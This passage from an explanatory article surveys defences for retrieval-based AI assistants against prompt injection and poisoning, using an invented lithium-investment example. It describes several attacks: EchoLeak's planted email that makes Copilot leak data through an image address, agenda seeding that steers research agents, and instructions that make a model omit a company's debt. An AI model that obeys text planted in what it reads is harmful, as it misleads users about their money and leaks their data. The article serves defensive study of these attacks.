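Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer. For biographies, the researchers set α to 0.4 and β to 4, so with five answers the threshold is two. With the same settings for the Larkmoor question, the software would discard the word "debt" if only the filing mentioned the company's debt. The client's answer would then omit the debt, even though the model had ignored the attacker's instruction.

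The other method combines the answers one token at a time. For each possible next token, software adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each passage separately. If the token with the highest total is far enough ahead of the second, the software uses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would choose without any documents. This fallback works reasonably well for grammar, which the model can complete without help, but the model may know very little about a company like Larkmoor.

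Separating the passages also prevents the model from combining facts from different passages. This stops InceptionRAG, which splits a false conclusion between two documents, but it can block legitimate reasoning too. To judge the company's risk, an assistant may need the debt from a filing and the lithium price from a news article. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that didn't require such combinations. They could put several passages in each group, and in one test groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy. But larger groups leave fewer votes and a weaker guarantee.

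*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later design, draws many overlapping subsets from the retrieved passages and combines the results mathematically. By default, the system retrieves eight passages and draws subsets of three, so the model can connect facts within a subset. One poisoned passage appears in 21 of the 56 possible subsets, or 37.5%. If two passages are poisoned, at least one of them appears in 36 subsets, or 64%, so clean subsets are in the minority even though three-quarters of the passages are clean.

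### EchoLeak, an attack that needed an action

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers workers' questions from their emails and files. The attacker sent a worker an email containing instructions to the assistant. When the worker later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material. The instructions led the model to put some of that material into the address of an image in its answer. The worker's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the material to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

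Much like the Larkmoor attack, EchoLeak begins when the system retrieves a stranger's text because it seems relevant. But EchoLeak does harm only if the worker's software contacts an outside server, and a program can block that request without judging whether the answer is accurate or fair. Luo and colleagues warn that any outside resource a report loads automatically can carry data out in this way, so an operator has good reason to forbid such loading altogether.

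### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, apply this principle to all of an assistant's actions. In their design, CaMeL, one model plans the work and another reads untrusted documents. Suppose the wealth manager's client asks the assistant to summarise the latest lithium note and email the summary to their spouse:

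1. The planning model receives only the client's request and writes a short program to find the note, summarise it, look up the spouse's address and send the email.
2. The reading model receives the note and writes the summary. It can't send emails or use any other tool.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each piece of information came from and who may receive it.
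4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those records against the operator's rules. It might allow an address from the client's contacts but refuse one from a web page.

A planted instruction can mislead the reading model, but it can't add a step to a program that the planning model has already written. In an attack like EchoLeak, the interpreter could block private data from being sent to an address taken from a stranger's email. This protection doesn't rely on the model recognising an attack, but the restrictions make the system somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle things like email and bank payments, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

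The protection is incomplete even for actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks in their own system, one of them triggered when the attacker causes an error. Some tasks also require a document to determine the action. If a user asks the assistant to check an email for meeting requests and add them to a calendar, the email has to supply the details.

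*PlanGuard* (2026) has the same problem. It uses an isolated planner and a separate model that verifies the agent's actions, which adds two model calls. If a user tells the agent to pay the bill in an email, the planner can derive from the request that a payment is expected, but it has no independent source for details such as the amount. A planted email could therefore change the details of an action the user requested.

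### Why limits on actions don't protect the advice

When the client asks whether lithium mining suits their pension, a system like CaMeL needs only a simple plan to search for relevant passages, have the reading model write an answer and show that answer to the client. If the reading model follows the Larkmoor instruction, it recommends the company and leaves out its debt, but the plan doesn't change. The assistant still only displays an answer, as the client asked, without sending private data or buying shares.

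CaMeL's developers say their design doesn't aim to prevent this kind of attack. Their example is an assistant that misreports the contents of an email without leaking any data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* adds that this undefended channel grows as people act on more text written by agents. CaMeL could still help indirectly because it records where data came from, so the wealth manager's app could show that material in the answer came from an unknown website.

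Deep-research agents pose a further problem because each search depends on what earlier ones found, so they can't fix their whole plan in advance. Luo and colleagues explain that a system like CaMeL can stop such an agent from sending its report to the wrong person but can't protect the direction of the research.

Researchers tested an attack they call agenda seeding, in which the attacker's pages contain no instructions and only introduce an invented measure for comparing products. Across 3,520 runs in an offline test environment, agents made the attacker's chosen product their top pick in 16–28% of reports. Planted instructions and ordinary optimisation for AI search had almost no effect with the same budget. Detectors for planted instructions and keeping the agent's searches close to the original question both failed against agenda seeding.

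For Larkmoor, the attacker could invent a measure of "resilience" that counts extraction costs and ignores debt. An agent that adopted it might compare every lithium producer accurately and still recommend the wrong one. The experiment shows that an attacker can change an agent's conclusion without giving it an order or making it take a forbidden action. It used an artificial collection, so its rates don't show how often such pages would work on the live web.

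### Checking the answer before the client reads it

If the harm is in the answer, the firm has to examine the answer. The most common check breaks it into claims and tests whether the cited passage supports each one. This catches claims the model has made up, but Luo and colleagues point out that it confirms only that an answer agrees with its sources, not that the sources are true. If the checker is also a language model, it has to read the planted passage too, so the hidden instruction could influence the checker as well.

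A stricter rule would allow a recommendation only if independent sources support it. In the Larkmoor answer, only the attacker's report calls the company low-risk, so the software would remove that recommendation or send it to an adviser. Software can count sources reliably, but it can't easily tell whether one person wrote several of them. In HAE-GEO, a test of ten search agents cited by Luo and colleagues, the agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when planted pages supported one another. Prompting the agents to verify claims made them check more, but they seldom corrected a claim they had already accepted.

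Luo and colleagues also tried labelling evidence by origin to counter agenda seeding. This didn't reduce research quality, but an attacker could get around it by spreading the bait across several websites. The wealth manager would therefore do better to require support from a source that outsiders can't write to, such as the licensed feed. Software should enforce this requirement after the model has written its answer, because the model might ignore a requirement that appears only in the prompt.

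Xu and colleagues describe RAGShield, which compares numerical claims across sources and over time. This could expose a false claim, such as an invented debt figure, if the genuine filing were available, but it could not expose an omission.

To deal with omissions, the firm could keep a list of facts that every recommendation must include. Whenever the assistant recommended a company, ordinary software would fetch that company's debt, cash and any auditor's warning from the licensed feed and display them beside the answer. The Larkmoor passage couldn't remove these facts because no language model would be choosing them. This suggestion follows from how the attack works, but none of the studies above tested it. It would cover only the risks the firm had thought to list.

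Human approval works best when the reviewer has something definite to check. A person approving a payment can compare the recipient and amount with what they intended. An adviser approving an answer about lithium has a harder task, because they have to notice what is missing. Frequent requests also lead to approval fatigue, where people stop reading and just agree. The firm could make the adviser's task easier by requiring approval only for recommendations of particular companies, and by providing the list of required facts and the origin of every source.

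### Tracing a bad answer to the planted text

Suppose an adviser notices a few weeks later that the assistant has been calling Larkmoor low-risk. The firm needs to find out which passage caused this and who else received the same advice. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) introduces RAGCharacter, a method for finding the responsible words within a retrieved passage.

RAGCharacter logs each question, the retrieved passages, the exact prompt and the answer. When someone flags an answer, the software hides part of the logged prompt and has the model answer again. If the bad answer disappears, the hidden part probably contributed to it.

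The software first looks for a passage that contains the wrong answer and hides just those words. If that doesn't work, it hides up to five whole passages in turn, then up to five sentences in the most suspicious passage, then shorter phrases. Finally, it keeps halving the suspicious text to find the shortest part whose removal still changes the answer. It can run up to three rounds in case several pieces of text are responsible.

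Cui and Liu tested the method on five kinds of poisoning attack. They scored how closely the highlighted text matched the planted text. A perfect match scores 1, and highlighting too much or too little lowers the score. For comparison, they adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, two earlier methods that identify whole passages. The table gives the range of average scores across the five attacks for four open models.

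| Method | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.85–0.98 | 0.77–0.95 |
| RAGForensics, adapted | 0.36–0.72 | 0.28–0.66 |
| RAGOrigin, adapted | 0.38–0.82 | 0.38–0.70 |

The test favours RAGCharacter in two ways. The researchers adapted the competing methods themselves, and they counted only cases where the model's wrong answer matched one in a planted text. RAGCharacter starts by searching for that kind of match, which Cui and Liu acknowledge may make it better at finding explicit false claims than other kinds of poison. All the questions had short factual answers, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it would work on financial advice.

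When the Larkmoor instruction mainly makes the model omit the debt, the answer contains no obvious phrase to search for. The firm could instead count how often the model recommends Larkmoor as low-risk with and without the suspicious passage, a comparison that Turrin's test of the RWA.io report lacked.

It would have to run each version several times. Suppose the model recommends Larkmoor on 30% of runs with the original prompt (an invented figure). If hiding the passage had no effect, a single new run would still not recommend Larkmoor 70% of the time. Ten such runs in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so they would be much better evidence that hiding the passage had an effect.

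The firm might wrongly clear the planted passage if it checked only whether the debt was missing from the new answer. In the invented retrieval example, the passage had displaced the filing, and hiding the passage in the logged prompt wouldn't bring the filing back. The new answer would still leave out the debt because none of the remaining passages mentioned it. Cui and Liu keep the original retrieval results fixed so that investigators can repeat the test, and they leave the effect of searching again to future work.

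Once the firm has found the source, it must decide how much to delete. Removing only the planted words makes sense if an attacker has added a comment to a useful discussion. But the attacker wrote the whole Larkmoor report, so the firm should delete every passage from it, along with any copies in analysts' folders and any answers the assistant has saved. It should also block the website, or the next web search could retrieve the report again.

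The logs can then identify other clients who may have received bad advice. In the invented weak-retrieval case, the retriever returned the planted passage for about 50 of every 1,000 questions, and the model followed it in 45 of those. The firm could review all 50 answers and contact the clients who received misleading ones. Tran and colleagues describe tracing methods as still mostly diagnosing attacks rather than preventing them, and some of those clients may already have bought the shares. The filing on Larkmoor's debt will, however, be back in the top five when the next client asks.
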